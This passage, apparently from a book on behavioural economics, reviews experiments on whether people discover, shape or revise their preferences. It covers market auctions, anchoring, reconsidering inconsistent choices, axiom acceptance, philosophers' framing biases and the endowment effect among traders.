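Shaping can also produce results that look like discovery. In the mug experiment described earlier, people wanted about $7 to sell a mug that others valued at about $3. Several studies found that this gap shrinks when people trade repeatedly, and some economists took this to mean that the market was removing a bias. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007) point out a problem with the auctions these studies used in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder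 buys at the second-highest bid, which is well above what the typical bidder offers. When people are selling, the price is well below what the typical seller asks. If everyone moves towards the last price they saw, buyers will raise their bids and sellers will lower their asks, so the gap will close whether or not anyone has discovered anything.

In a study by Jack Knetsch, Fang-Fang Tang and Richard Thaler, the effect of repeated auctions on how people valued coffee mugs depended on the auction's rules. In ten-person auctions at the second price, buyers' values rose over the rounds and sellers' values fell. At the ninth price, the reverse happened. If the first result revealed people's true preferences, it is hard to see why the same amount of practice with the same kind of mug should have had the opposite effect.

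Markets can also correct real errors. In what Loomes and colleagues call market discipline, people correct the errors that cost them something. For example, a woman might bid £6 for a mug that is really worth £4 to her.

| Price | What happens | What she learns |
|---|---|---|
| £7 | She does not buy | Nothing, since she would not have bought at her true value either |
| £5 | She buys and loses £1 | She bid too much |
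| £3 | She buys and gains £1 | Nothing, since she would also have bought at her true value |

Her bid is wrong by the same amount in each case, but she gets a reason to change it only when the price falls between her true value and her bid. So even after many rounds, market discipline corrects mainly the people whose values are close to the price, and the rest can stay wrong indefinitely.

Loomes and colleagues designed an experiment to separate this mechanism from shaping. They confirmed that the gap between buying and selling values shrinks with repetition, but preference reversals, in which people choose one bet and put a higher price on the other, persisted. So market experience seems to remove some anomalies but not all, and the pull of past prices is itself an anomaly.

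As we saw, money pumps can make preference reversals rarer. Loomes and colleagues describe work by Todd Cherry, Thomas Crocker and Jason Shogren in which people who had lost money to a money pump also became more consistent about hypothetical lotteries for experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. They did this mainly by lowering their prices for the bets with a small chance of a large prize. Choosing those bets more often would also have removed the conflict, and people can't tell from their losses whether the price or the choice was mistaken.

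### Coherent arbitrariness

Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec tested an extreme case of shaping in 2003. They asked students whether they would buy various products, including wine and computer accessories, for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay for each product. Those with higher digits tended to offer more, although the digits had nothing to do with the products. But nearly all the students offered more for the better of two wines.

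Ariely and colleagues called this combination coherent arbitrariness. Suppose that one student, whose number ends in 12, offers $8 for an ordinary wine and $12 for a better one, and that another, whose number ends in 87, offers $24 and $36. Both sensibly value the better wine more, at one and a half times the price of the ordinary one. We could add more wines and test each student's preferences for cycles without finding any. Yet the students might have offered each other's prices if they had been given each other's numbers. Once a person has set a first price, she can make her later prices fit it, and the resulting pattern can look like stable preferences.

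If this is common, practice could make people's values more consistent by tying them all to the same arbitrary starting point. Ariely and colleagues also found that the anchor still influenced the values people stated in repeated markets.

Evidence for the anchoring effect is mixed. Drew Fudenberg and colleagues in 2012, and Zacharias Maniadis and colleagues in 2014, found effects that were weak or not statistically significant. Tufano also tried to use anchors to push his markets towards different prices, by asking students about amounts of 5p, 25p or £1.25 before the bidding began, but this had no significant effect. He suspected his method was responsible, because his students answered a list of yes-or-no questions about particular prices, whereas Ariely's had to come up with a figure themselves.

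We should therefore doubt that a random number, such as a social security number, can easily triple what someone will pay for a bottle of wine. But the broader worry remains, because Tufano's markets diverged even though his anchors failed. The accidental make-up of each group was enough to start them in different directions.

### Whether choosing changes liking

The evidence that choosing creates preferences once seemed overwhelming. In classic experiments starting in the 1950s, people rated a set of objects, chose between two they had rated about equally, and then rated everything again. They usually rated the chosen object higher than before and the rejected one lower. Psychologists attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having given up something good, which people relieve by changing how they feel about the options.

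In 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that the same result can occur when nobody's preferences change. Suppose a woman usually rates one painting 7 out of 10 and another 5, but her ratings vary a little from day to day, and today she gives both a 6. Offered a choice, she will probably take the one she likes more. When she rates them again, she will tend to return to 7 and 5. The chosen painting seems to have gained a point and the rejected one to have lost one, but the choice only revealed a difference that the first ratings had missed.

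Later researchers avoided this problem by controlling which object people chose, often through deception. Some used card tricks to swap the chosen object for the rejected one, and others told participants they had made a subliminal choice. These studies still found that people came to like what they thought they had chosen. But the studies relied on ratings and hypothetical choices, often about loosely described options such as holiday destinations known only by name.

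Alós-Ferrer and Granic designed a test with real money and no deception. Each participant first chose between a target lottery and another that was obviously better or obviously worse. The experimenters randomly assigned the better or worse alternative, so they could predict whether a participant would choose the target, and the choice taught the participant nothing about the target. Participants later chose between the target and a new lottery, where neither was clearly better. If choosing creates liking, those who had chosen the target earlier should have picked it more often than those who had rejected it, but the two groups picked it almost equally often.

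The experiment was large, and Alós-Ferrer and Granic committed to their analysis in advance, so it is good evidence that merely choosing a lottery does not make people like it more. It is weaker evidence about hard choices, because the first choice was easy by design and participants gave up nothing of value. Someone who chooses a career in the church over one in the army gives up a good deal and has strong motives to conclude that she was right. Alós-Ferrer and Granic regard the effect of such trade-offs on later economic choices as an open question.

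### Learning when the right answer is known

In all of these experiments, nobody knows what the participants' true preferences are, or whether they have any. Experimenters can avoid this problem by inducing a value, which means fixing in advance what an object is worth to the participant. For example, they may give her a card and promise to buy it back for $2. If she prefers more money to less, the correct value of the card is $2, and they can score her answers against that.

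Timothy Cason and Charles Plott used a card like this in an experiment they published in 2014. Participants named the lowest price at which they would sell it, and the experimenters then drew a price at random. If the random price was higher than the participant's, she sold the card at that price. Otherwise she kept it and collected $2. The best answer under these rules is $2. A participant who names $2.50 may miss a chance to sell at $2.30, and one who names $1.50 may have to sell at $1.70.

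Many participants nevertheless named some other price. They apparently misunderstood the rules, for instance by treating the task as an ordinary sale in which the seller gets whatever price she asks. Cason and Plott could tell that these prices were mistakes because the card was worth $2 to everyone. If the object had been a mug, an economist might have taken the same prices for unusual preferences.

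*Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2019) cites work by Charles Noussair and colleagues showing that participants in such tasks can converge on the induced value with repetition. Plott's hypothesis predicts this, and here we can check that people are converging on the right answer and not merely on a steady one. But the participants only had to learn how the auction worked, since the experimenters had already told them what the object was worth. The grant officer already knows how to award a grant, but she has no stated value, like the $2, to judge it by.

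Delaney and colleagues ran an experiment in which participants did have to learn what things were worth to them. They gave 646 online participants an income to spend over 10 or 20 rounds on bread and nine imaginary fruits. Every unit cost the same. Bread was always worth 65 points, and each fruit had a fixed value between 50 and 80 that differed from person to person. Participants started with a rough guess at each fruit's value, and the guess could be wrong by up to 25 points in some groups and 49 in others. They had to buy at least one unit of a fruit to learn its true value. They could then convert their points into money.

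Trying a fruit has a cost, because the participant gives up bread to do it. Suppose a fruit is equally likely to be worth 50 or 70. On average it is worth 60, so trying one unit instead of bread loses 5 points. If it turns out to be worth 70, she gains 5 points every time she buys it from then on. With n later chances to buy one unit, her expected gain from trying is

½ × 5 × n = 2.5n.

Trying a new fruit is worthwhile only if she will have more than two later chances to choose it. Delaney and colleagues therefore expected people to leave more fruits untried when they had fewer rounds or when the fruits were rarely available, and the results supported this.

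Participants changed their choices often in the early rounds, as they sampled fruits and learned what they were worth. Then they sampled less and their choices settled. Most people learned most of the values, but not all. The points they lost by not knowing the rest declined over time, then levelled off above zero. So even after their choices had settled, some participants were still passing over fruits they would have done better to buy.

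The remaining errors also tended to be underestimates. Suppose bread is worth 65, and a participant guesses that a fruit worth 52 is worth 75. She buys it, finds it worse than bread, and never buys it again. If she guesses that another fruit, worth 78, is worth only 55, she has no reason to buy it, so she never learns that she loses 13 points each time she chooses bread. Because people correct their overestimates but not their underestimates, after a while the things they have not tried are, on average, better than they think.

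Plott's hypothesis is true by design in this experiment, since each participant has fixed preferences and can discover any of them by buying a single unit. Even so, participants' choices could become stable before they had discovered all their preferences. An economist who saw only the later rounds would have concluded that some participants preferred bread to a fruit that was worth more to them.

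## What people do when shown their own inconsistencies

Savage broke a principle of his own theory when Allais questioned him, then noticed the conflict and reversed one of his answers. His original answer was an untutored choice, made before any practice, feedback or review. His new answer was a reconsidered choice, made after seeing a conflict among earlier choices. Savage thought his reconsidered choice was the better guide to what he wanted. But he had written the theory, so his change of mind is weak evidence of what anyone else would do. Since the 1960s, experimenters have shown other people the conflicts in their choices and let them decide what to change.

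### Early tests

In 1968 Kenneth MacCrimmon tested a group of business executives. They made some choices, read arguments for and against five principles of decision theory, and talked the principles over with him for about half an hour. Then he let them revise their choices. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) reports that most of the executives' choices agreed with the principles either at the start or after the discussion. Several later researchers worried that MacCrimmon had steered the executives towards agreement without meaning to.

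In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky used written arguments instead. In an experiment with 29 people and hypothetical prizes, few changed their choices after reading why those choices broke Savage's principle. In another experiment, people read an argument for each side before facing the Allais problem. They rated the argument against the principle as more convincing, yet most made the choices it requires. MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson found a similar mismatch in 1979, when they asked people to rate 20 rules. People typically gave higher ratings to rules that conflict with expected utility theory, but their choices often contradicted their ratings. Such results make it hard to tell what the participants thought of the axioms.

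Slovic and Tversky also described a trade-off in all such experiments. The more an experimenter does to make sure that people understand an axiom, the more pressure they may feel to accept it. An experimenter who explains nothing avoids most of this pressure, but can't tell whether people who keep conflicting answers have noticed the conflict. Zachary Breig and Paul Feldman gave people 25 risky choices twice, then let them revise some of their answers without mentioning any axiom. Average consistency with expected utility theory, measured by a version of Afriat's index, rose from 0.676 to 0.761, about a quarter of the way to a perfect score of 1. This suggests that some people move towards the theory even when nobody points out a conflict.

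### The same gamble in two formats

Benjamin and colleagues looked for a way to make conflicts obvious without stating an axiom. They asked 596 students at Cornell University to imagine investing for retirement. At 35, the investor chooses between a safe plan and a risky one. If she takes the risky plan, chance determines which of two further choices she faces at 50. In one version, she could spend the following amounts each year after retiring.

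- **Safe plan:** $100,000.
- **Risky plan, if things go well:** a choice between $150,000 for certain and an even chance of $225,000 or $108,000.
- **Risky plan, if things go badly:** a choice between $72,000 for certain and an even chance of $108,000 or $52,000.

The students chose among these plans in seven formats. For example, an investor might take the risky plan, intending to play safe if things go well and gamble if they go badly. One format shows this as a coin toss for $150,000, followed by a second toss if she loses. Another shows it as a single lottery with a 50% chance of $150,000, a 25% chance of $108,000 and a 25% chance of $52,000. The chances are the same, so under expected utility theory the format should make no difference. In one such pair of questions, 25% of the students picked one option in the two-stage format, and 43% picked the same option in the single-stage format.

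Benjamin and colleagues defined six rules, each requiring a person to make the same choice in two formats. Together with transitivity, completeness and continuity, these rules are equivalent to expected utility theory for choices over time. Independence is hard to grasp all at once, so breaking it into small steps lets people see what they would be accepting.

After the students made their untutored choices, the computer showed them each conflicting pair on one screen and asked whether the two situations were different enough for different choices to make sense. A student who said no could apply either choice to both situations, reverse both choices, or change her mind and keep both. When a student's choices formed a cycle, the computer asked whether she would like to rank the options, with a box to tick if she would not. About half of the pairs shown were placebos, whose choices were already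 consistent.

Some of the students came back two to four weeks later and went through everything again. The results below are for these 237.

| | Start of first session | End of second session |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistencies between formats, as a share of those possible | 22.4% | 8.4% |
| Intransitivities, as a share of those possible | 38.1% | 5.3% |
| Median number of inconsistencies | 6 | 1 |
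| Students with no inconsistencies | 4.0% | 33.8% |

Students revised their choices 46.0% of the time when shown an inconsistent pair and 1.9% of the time when shown a placebo pair. They resolved 73% of their cycles. Some of the improvement was lost between sessions, with inconsistencies rising from 11.0% at the end of the first to 15.1% at the start of the second. But most students saw different amounts of money in the second session, so remembering their answers could not alone explain why they did better than at the start of the first.

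Students resisted one of the six rules. It requires an investor to make the same choices for age 50 whether she considers them alone or as part of a plan that begins with turning down the safe $100,000. They broke this rule 13.9% of the time at the start and 14.2% at the end. They may have cared about what they had given up, like Maurice, for whom staying at home was different when he could have gone mountaineering. Benjamin and colleagues tested one version of this idea, that giving up a sure amount makes people more willing to gamble. But about as many students became more cautious as became bolder, so it is still unclear what they were responding to.

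Reconsideration had no clear effect on how much the students disliked risk. Their choices drifted slightly towards the riskier options, by about 0.4 percentage points at each stage. Benjamin and colleagues also fitted a model in which each choice reflects the student's attitude to risk plus a random error. In the model, average risk aversion did not clearly change, while the variance of the errors fell by about 70%. They suggest the drift arose because most of these students were happy to take the risks on offer, so their errors mainly made them look more cautious than they were. This explanation depends on the model, which assumes that everyone's real preferences obey expected utility theory, so it cannot show whether the students' departures from the theory were errors.

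### What the students said about their changes

Students who resolved an inconsistency could say why. In 45.7% of cases they said they had made a mistake when they first chose, and in 38.4% they picked "Answering all of these questions made me change what I want." Benjamin and colleagues take both answers as support for the rule. They argue that the second suggests that thinking about the questions helped students understand their preferences. But a student who picked that answer may have meant it literally. If her wants changed during the experiment, her untutored choice could have been right for her when she made it.

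When students kept an inconsistency, they said in 56.8% of cases that the situations really were different, and in 24.9% that some options were equally good. Only the first is a reason to reject the rule.

In 160 cases, students refused to rank the options in a cycle. In almost half of these cases, they said they did not know which option they preferred, which suggests a gap in their preferences rather than a settled cycle. In another 20%, they said they felt like Ian Trantivi, an imaginary game-show winner who prefers the first prize to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Just before making their untutored choices, more than half of the students had said they could imagine feeling like Ian. Most of them nevertheless ranked the options when the computer showed them a cycle of their own.

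### Asking people which rules they want

Nielsen and Rehbeck began by asking people which axioms they wanted to follow. They recruited 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, and presented each axiom as a rule that could make a choice for them, with real money at stake. Coloured circles stood for lotteries with prizes of up to $30, but participants did not know which lotteries. Participants who accepted the transitivity rule and later chose A over B and B over C would automatically get A rather than C, while those who rejected the rule would choose between A and C themselves.

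People might accept a rule just because an experimenter offers it, or to avoid having to choose. To measure this, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the reverse of each axiom, such as a rule that gives C to someone who prefers A to B and B to C. Participants accepted the axioms about 85% of the time and the reversed rules about 10% of the time.

Accepting an axiom did not make people more likely to follow it. Those who had accepted one broke it in 30% of the questions designed to test it, and those who had rejected it broke it in 24%, a difference that could be due to chance. Nielsen and Rehbeck then showed people each conflict between an axiom they had accepted and their lottery choices. In 47% of the 468 violations, people changed their lottery choices to fit the axiom. In 13% they gave up the axiom, in 37% they left the conflict unresolved, and in the remaining 3% they made some other change.

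Fatigue may explain why people left some conflicts alone. They left 31% alone the first time they faced a conflict for a given axiom and 40% the last time, though this difference too could be chance. Another version charged people $1 to choose for themselves, which led them to accept more rules and so face more conflicts. In that version, the share left alone rose from 33% to 65%.

The average also hides large differences between axioms.

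| Axiom | What it requires | Violations | Changed the choice | Gave up the axiom | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer twice | If you pick A over B once, you do so again | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | If you pick A from A, B and C, you also pick A from A and B | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | If you pick A over B and B over C, you pick A over C | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
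| Branch independence | If two lotteries share a part, replacing it in both does not change your choice | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | If you pick A over B, you also do so when each is mixed with C | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Stochastic dominance | You pick the lottery with the better chances of larger prizes | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |

People were least likely to correct violations of the three axioms that involve mixing probabilities, including stochastic dominance, the axiom they accepted most often, at 90%. Few people would knowingly prefer worse odds of winning the same money, so many of those who kept these conflicts probably hadn't understood them. If so, we can't assume that people have thought through and endorsed every choice they keep after being shown a conflict.

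### Checking the result axiom by axiom

Reversed rules are also a useful comparison when people revise their choices. If people revise just as readily to fit a reversed rule they have accepted as to fit the axiom, their revisions show a willingness to follow rules rather than any special respect for the axioms. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) made this comparison in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysing Nielsen and Rehbeck's data one axiom at a time and allowing for correlation between answers from the same person. People clearly revised more towards the axiom than towards its reverse for only two axioms, transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives.

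Bayle and colleagues conclude that people see violations of these two axioms as mistakes, and that there is no evidence that they see violations of the other four that way. For some of the four, however, there was little data. Because so few people accepted the reversed rules, the comparison for giving the same answer twice includes only seven violations of the reversed rule, and the comparison for branch independence includes only eight. With numbers this small, a real difference could easily go undetected.

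The evidence on independence is stronger, because Nielsen and Rehbeck also tested it online with 500 people. When these participants broke a rule they had accepted, they changed their choices to fit independence 31% of the time and to fit its reverse equally often. Those who scored below average on a test of reflective thinking were twice as likely to change their choices to fit independence as to give it up (36% against 17%). Those who scored above average did each about equally often. If careful thought led people to accept independence, we would expect the high scorers to favour it more.

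Bayle and colleagues then ran a new experiment with 451 Americans that tested only independence of irrelevant alternatives. It confirmed the original results for that axiom, although the effects were smaller. They also cite recent work by Humphrey and Kruse in which people kept violating independence after reading Savage's arguments for it, much as Slovic and Tversky had found fifty years earlier. Savage's own change of mind therefore seems less typical than the averages suggest.

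### Showing people a reason to break the rule

Benjamin and colleagues suspected that Nielsen and Rehbeck had made the axioms look too attractive. A rule about coloured circles is simple and neat, and participants saw nothing on the screen to remind them why they might want to break it. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, added such reminders by telling participants what each lottery would pay for every number the computer might draw, as in this example.

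| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second lottery | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries have a 20% chance of paying €30. The first has a 42% chance of paying €9 and the second only 38%, so stochastic dominance requires people to take the first. But someone who takes it and sees the number fall in the last column will win nothing and know she could have had €30. She might accept slightly worse odds to avoid that regret. In an earlier experiment with a similar pair, 42% of people took the dominated lottery.

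Herweg and colleagues also dropped the reversed rules, which may have made the real axioms look good by comparison, and described the axioms as "choice assistants". At the end, they let all 237 participants revise everything, including people who had rejected an axiom or never broken it. Participants accepted the axioms 61% of the time on average, ranging from 83% for stochastic dominance to 40% for branch independence. Of the violations they could clearly classify, about 70% were intentional and 30% were mistakes.

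Regret may not explain the difference from Nielsen and Rehbeck's results. About half of the participants saw the lotteries in a table like the one above, which makes the possible regrets easy to see, but they behaved much like the others, who read the same information as a list. The other changes to the design may have mattered more, and so may the way Herweg and colleagues counted violations. They call a violation a mistake if the person ends up accepting the axiom and obeying it, and intentional if she ends up rejecting the axiom and still breaking it. A tired participant who rejected an axiom at the start and then changed nothing would count as breaking it intentionally. Nielsen and Rehbeck never asked people like her to revise, so they could not count her. Leaving her out made their results look more favourable to the axioms, but counting her violation as intentional may make Herweg and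 colleagues' results look too unfavourable.

### Other signs of a bad choice

An economist might look for signs other than a broken axiom that a choice could be improved. Bernheim and colleagues tested three methods for doing this in experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. They focused on two common patterns, caution about small gambles and the common-ratio version of the Allais paradox.

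They also gave people tasks that looked like lotteries but involved no risk, so each had a known best answer. Suppose a lottery offers an even chance of $20 or nothing. A risk-free counterpart might pay half of $20, or $10, for certain. Someone who prefers $8 to the lottery may simply dislike risk, but someone who prefers $8 to the risk-free payment has made an error.

| Method | What counts as a warning sign | What it implies about the two patterns |
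|---|---|---|
| Comprehension checks | The person misunderstands the options | Neither pattern is due to improvable choices |
| Stated confidence | The person is unsure about her choice | The absence of the patterns is due to improvable choices |
| Pattern matching | The same pattern appears in tasks where it is certainly an error | Both patterns are due to improvable choices |

So an economist who relied on stated confidence would want to correct people who lack the patterns that an economist who relied on pattern matching would want to remove.

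Comprehension checks detect only the misunderstandings the tester thought to ask about. In the risk-free tasks, where Bernheim and colleagues knew the best answers, the checks missed a substantial share of the suboptimal choices. They may well miss bad choices between lotteries too, so even if people pass them, the two patterns may not reflect real preferences.

Stated confidence has the opposite problem, because people can report low confidence in choices that nobody could improve. People often said they were unsure because they did not know how a gamble would turn out. Others found the options almost equally good or could not say what ought to matter. For that last reason, the grant officer could feel unsure about choosing programme A over programme C even if she understood both perfectly and no adviser could choose better for her.

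Pattern matching went wrong because some people mistook the risk-free tasks for gambles. They therefore treated both kinds of task alike, which does not show that they misjudged the real gambles. When Bernheim and colleagues stressed that a task involved no risk, or looked only at tasks that people had understood, the patterns became much weaker in the risk-free tasks but stayed strong in the risky ones.

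Bernheim and colleagues conclude that neither stated confidence nor pattern matching, in their current forms, can reliably find the bad choices that comprehension checks miss. They worry more about false alarms than missed errors, because governments might use these methods to justify overruling people. Pattern matching has a further problem when the choices are about values. An experimenter could give the officer fixed weights for life, sight and schooling and see whether she funds the programme with the highest total. If she often failed, we would know that she has trouble adding up benefits, but not whether her own weights are wrong.

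### From "revised" to "better"

Economists who prefer reconsidered choices have to rule out the possibility that people revise to please the experimenter. Benjamin and colleagues partly address this with placebos, in which they asked students about choices that were already consistent. Students changed only 1.9% of these choices, so they were not changing answers merely because someone had asked about them. But a student who thought the experimenters wanted consistency would also have left those choices alone, so the placebos do not rule out pressure to be consistent.

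The experiment gave students hints that consistency was the right answer. The screen told them that they had chosen one option in one question "but" the other option in another, and Benjamin and colleagues now think "and" would have been more neutral. The matching options also had the same labels in both formats. Very few students said they had chosen what they thought the experimenters wanted, and they said so less often after resolving a conflict (0.6%) than after keeping one (2.6%). This is mildly reassuring, though people may not notice such an influence or want to admit it. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that future experiments run stronger checks by giving the same label to options that really are different, to see whether people still match them, and by asking people whether they want to change a reconsidered choice back to the untutored one.

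Nielsen and Rehbeck's reversed rules give a rough idea of how much pressure there might be. People changed 20% of the choices that broke a reversed rule they had accepted, compared with 47% of those that broke a real axiom they had accepted. Hardly anyone has a good reason to obey a reversed rule, so much of that 20% probably comes from confusion or a general willingness to follow rules. Both may also explain some of the 47%.

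People may also want consistency for its own sake. A student could then resolve a conflict by picking either choice, without asking which one she preferred. Benjamin and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing the two sessions, since students who only wanted to be consistent might resolve the same conflict differently each time. Students' untutored choices matched across sessions 68.1% of the time and their final choices 72.2%, while random choices would have matched about 49% of the time.

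This is the best evidence that students were revising towards something stable. But the gain is only four percentage points, while the inconsistency rate fell by almost two-thirds. A habit, such as choosing the riskier option whenever in doubt, would also have made the two sessions more alike. Benjamin and colleagues checked for several simple rules of thumb and found little sign of them. They also thought students might revise towards the choice they had made in the simpler format, where it should be easier to see what one wants, but found no such tendency.

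Even if people revise sincerely, more reflection does not always bring them closer to what they value. Benjamin and colleagues assume that it usually does. Their standard, much like that of ideal-adviser theories, is what a person would choose after full deliberation and without errors of reasoning. They treat reconsidered choices as a step towards that standard. They acknowledge that a step towards ideal conditions might lead to a worse choice, as in the economic theory of the second best, where removing one of several faults can make things worse.

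The grant officer could run into this problem. Suppose she gives a year of schooling half the weight she would give it after full reflection, and believes programme C will reach eight hundred children when it will reach four hundred. The two errors cancel out, so she values C correctly by her own standard. If an adviser corrects only the number of children, she will value C at half of what she should and may wrongly move it to the bottom of her list. Benjamin and colleagues found no sign of students changing direction over successive rounds of review. This makes such reversals less likely in their experiment, but students who moved steadily further from their values would also have shown no change of direction.

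Different kinds of deliberation can also have different effects. In the disease problem, people choose differently depending on whether they read about lives saved or lives lost. When Paul Miller and N. S. Fagley asked people to write down reasons before choosing, the difference disappeared. Winston Sieck and Frank Yates repeated the exercise in three experiments and found that the difference shrank but remained. Other research has found that explaining one's reasoning can make people worse at solving problems that require a flash of insight and at making decisions when feelings matter. If the officer had to write down why sight matters less than life, she might give too much weight to whatever is easiest to put into words.

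Other researchers showed people both descriptions of such a problem at once, and the share who took the gamble fell between the shares for each description alone. James Druckman treated these combined answers as preferences free from the influence of either description. Barbara McNeil, Stephen Pauker and Tversky were more cautious, suggesting that the combined description might be more helpful because it draws attention to both sides of the outcome. But they concluded that we cannot tell from someone's choices which option she prefers if she chooses one way when she reads about survivors and the other way when she reads about deaths.

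## Whether experts and trained people value differently

Most participants in the experiments described so far were students or members of the public, with no special training in judging what matters. If training improves value judgement, highly trained people should judge differently from untrained people. Researchers have made this comparison for moral philosophers, market traders and people with extra schooling, mostly by measuring consistency.

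### Moral philosophers

Ethicists spend much of their time on imaginary cases such as the trolley problem, the pair of cases that Singer discussed. The versions used here are called Switch and Push. In Switch, a bystander can divert a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one. In Push, she can save the five only by pushing a hiker with a heavy backpack into the boxcar's path. People disagree about whether the two acts are equally bad, but their judgments should not depend on which case they read first.

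Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order does matter, and about as much for professional philosophers as for other people. Their later study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), included 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants rated Switch and either Push or Drop on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). In Drop, a lever opens a trapdoor under the victim.

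On average, participants rated Switch 3.2 when they read it first and 4.2 when they read it second. Their ratings of Push changed much less, from 5.5 to 5.2. When Push came first, many people condemned it and then condemned Switch as well, so more of them gave both cases the same rating.

| Participants and cases | Same rating for both, Switch first | Same rating for both, Switch second |
|---|---|---|
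| Everyone, Push and Switch | 24% | 45% |
| Everyone, Drop and Switch | 46% | 70% |
| Professors specialising in ethics, either pair | 26% | 56% |
| Other philosophers, either pair | 42% | 52% |

The ethics professors' larger shift could be due to chance, but it is no evidence that specialising in ethics helps. Time to think did not help either. Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the rest, but the order affected them just as much. It also had as much effect on philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about the trolley problem, or expertise on it, as on other philosophers.

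The same people answered versions of Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the options described how many people would die, and 32% chose it when they described how many would be saved. The figures for the other academics were 83% and 43%. Philosophers who called themselves experts on this effect were no less influenced by the wording.

These results measure consistency and do not show whether it is wrong to flip the switch, but they do put a lower limit on the number of errors. Participants saw one of the two wordings at random, so a gap of 47 percentage points suggests that at least 47% of the philosophers would have chosen differently had they read the other. If one option is better, each of those philosophers would be wrong under one of the wordings, although we cannot tell which.

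This reasoning assumes that the two wordings mean the same thing. The psychologist David Mandel has argued that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which could make it rational to answer the two versions differently. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that, if so, people should show the same pattern in the second problem they read. Participants' answers to the second problem were instead closer to an even split.

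Philosophers also hold general principles, which might be steadier than their reactions to cases. One is the doctrine of double effect, according to which it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect of pursuing it. In the 2012 study, 62% of philosophers endorsed this doctrine if they had read Switch before Push, and 46% if they had read Push first. This difference did not appear in the later study. There, whether philosophers had read Push or Drop affected their views on whether harming someone face to face is worse than harming them from a distance. It had no clear effect on other academics' views.

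Some evidence, though mixed, suggests that philosophers adjust their principles to fit the judgments they have just made about cases. If those judgments depend on the order of the questions, reflective equilibrium will make the principles depend on it too, and philosophers may be better than most people at finding principles that fit.

### Other biases, and an objection to the tests

Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested ethicists and laypeople on five kinds of framing. In one scenario, a man on a pier can make a noise to draw a shark away from five swimmers, but the shark will then kill a fisherman. Some participants read that he should make the noise, "which will result in the five swimmers being saved". Others read the same sentence, but with the fisherman being killed as the stated result.

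Across the five scenarios, framing influenced both groups. It influenced the ethicists somewhat less, but not significantly so in statistical terms. On the strictest test, framing affected the ethicists only in the disease problem, but it affected laypeople in the shark case as well. Horvath and Wiegmann see the shark case as a real advantage for the ethicists, but little comfort to anyone who wants to rely on ethicists' intuitions, because nobody could have predicted which biases the ethicists would escape.

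Some of the evidence that philosophers judge inconsistently has also weakened. Tobia and two colleagues reported in 2013 that philosophers judged the same act differently depending on whether they imagined doing it themselves or watching someone else do it. Horvath and Wiegmann looked for this bias in a larger experiment and concluded that it probably doesn't exist in philosophers or laypeople.

In *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, the philosopher Regina Rini objects that such experiments may not test expertise at all. She distinguishes having better intuitions from making better use of them. Philosophers might have the same unreliable first reactions as everyone else, but recognise which ones are shaky and leave them out of their theories. Rini also thinks it strange that philosophers would form a new reaction to a case they have taught for years when they could just remember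 their usual answer. If the experiments mainly recorded the reactions of people who had no settled view, they did not test the considered judgements on which philosophers try to build their theories.

The 2015 study weakens this objection, since philosophers who reported stable opinions were no steadier than the rest. But rating a case on a website still differs from defending a view in print, where critics can point out a bias that the author missed. In *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, Kauppinen similarly argues that skill with thought experiments involves considering them in context, so we should not expect it to show up when philosophers react to isolated cases. To test this, researchers would have to compare the views that philosophers reach after months of argument, but they have not yet found a good way to vary the order in which philosophers encounter cases over a career.

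### Experienced traders

The sellers in the mug experiment showed what economists call the endowment effect, a reluctance to part with what one already has. In a simpler test without money, the experimenter gives each person one of two objects at random and offers to swap it for the other. If owning an object makes no difference to how much people want it, the average swap rate will be 50%, whichever object is more popular. For example, if 70% of people prefer the first object, 30% of those who receive it will swap, as will 70% of those who receive the second, for an average of 50%.

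The economist John List ran this test at a sports-card show and published the results in 2003. About 45% of the professional dealers swapped one piece of memorabilia for another, compared with about 23% of the ordinary visitors. Visitors who normally made at least six trades a month showed no significant endowment effect. In a 2004 experiment, List found that people who traded sports cards very often were also more willing to swap mugs and chocolate bars.

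List suggested that experienced traders are more certain of what they want, much as Plott's discovery hypothesis predicts. Engelmann and Hollard (2009), in *A Shock Therapy Against the "Endowment Effect"*, found this hard to believe, because years of trading sports cards should not teach people how much they like chocolate. They proposed that people are often unsure about trading itself, and may worry that the other party will cheat them or that the experimenter will be offended if they give back a present.

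To separate this worry from uncertainty about the goods, they brought 74 people, mostly economics students, into a laboratory in Martinique for three rounds of trading in things like coffee, rice and notepads. In the free-trade groups, people chose whether to swap. In the forced-trade groups, anyone who still had the kind of good they started with had to hand it back. Afterwards, each person received either a rewritable DVD or a pack of paper and, alone with the experimenter, could swap it for the other.

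| Earlier practice | Swapped the paper | Swapped the DVD | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free trade | 25% | 39% | 32% |
| Forced trade | 55% | 38% | 46% |

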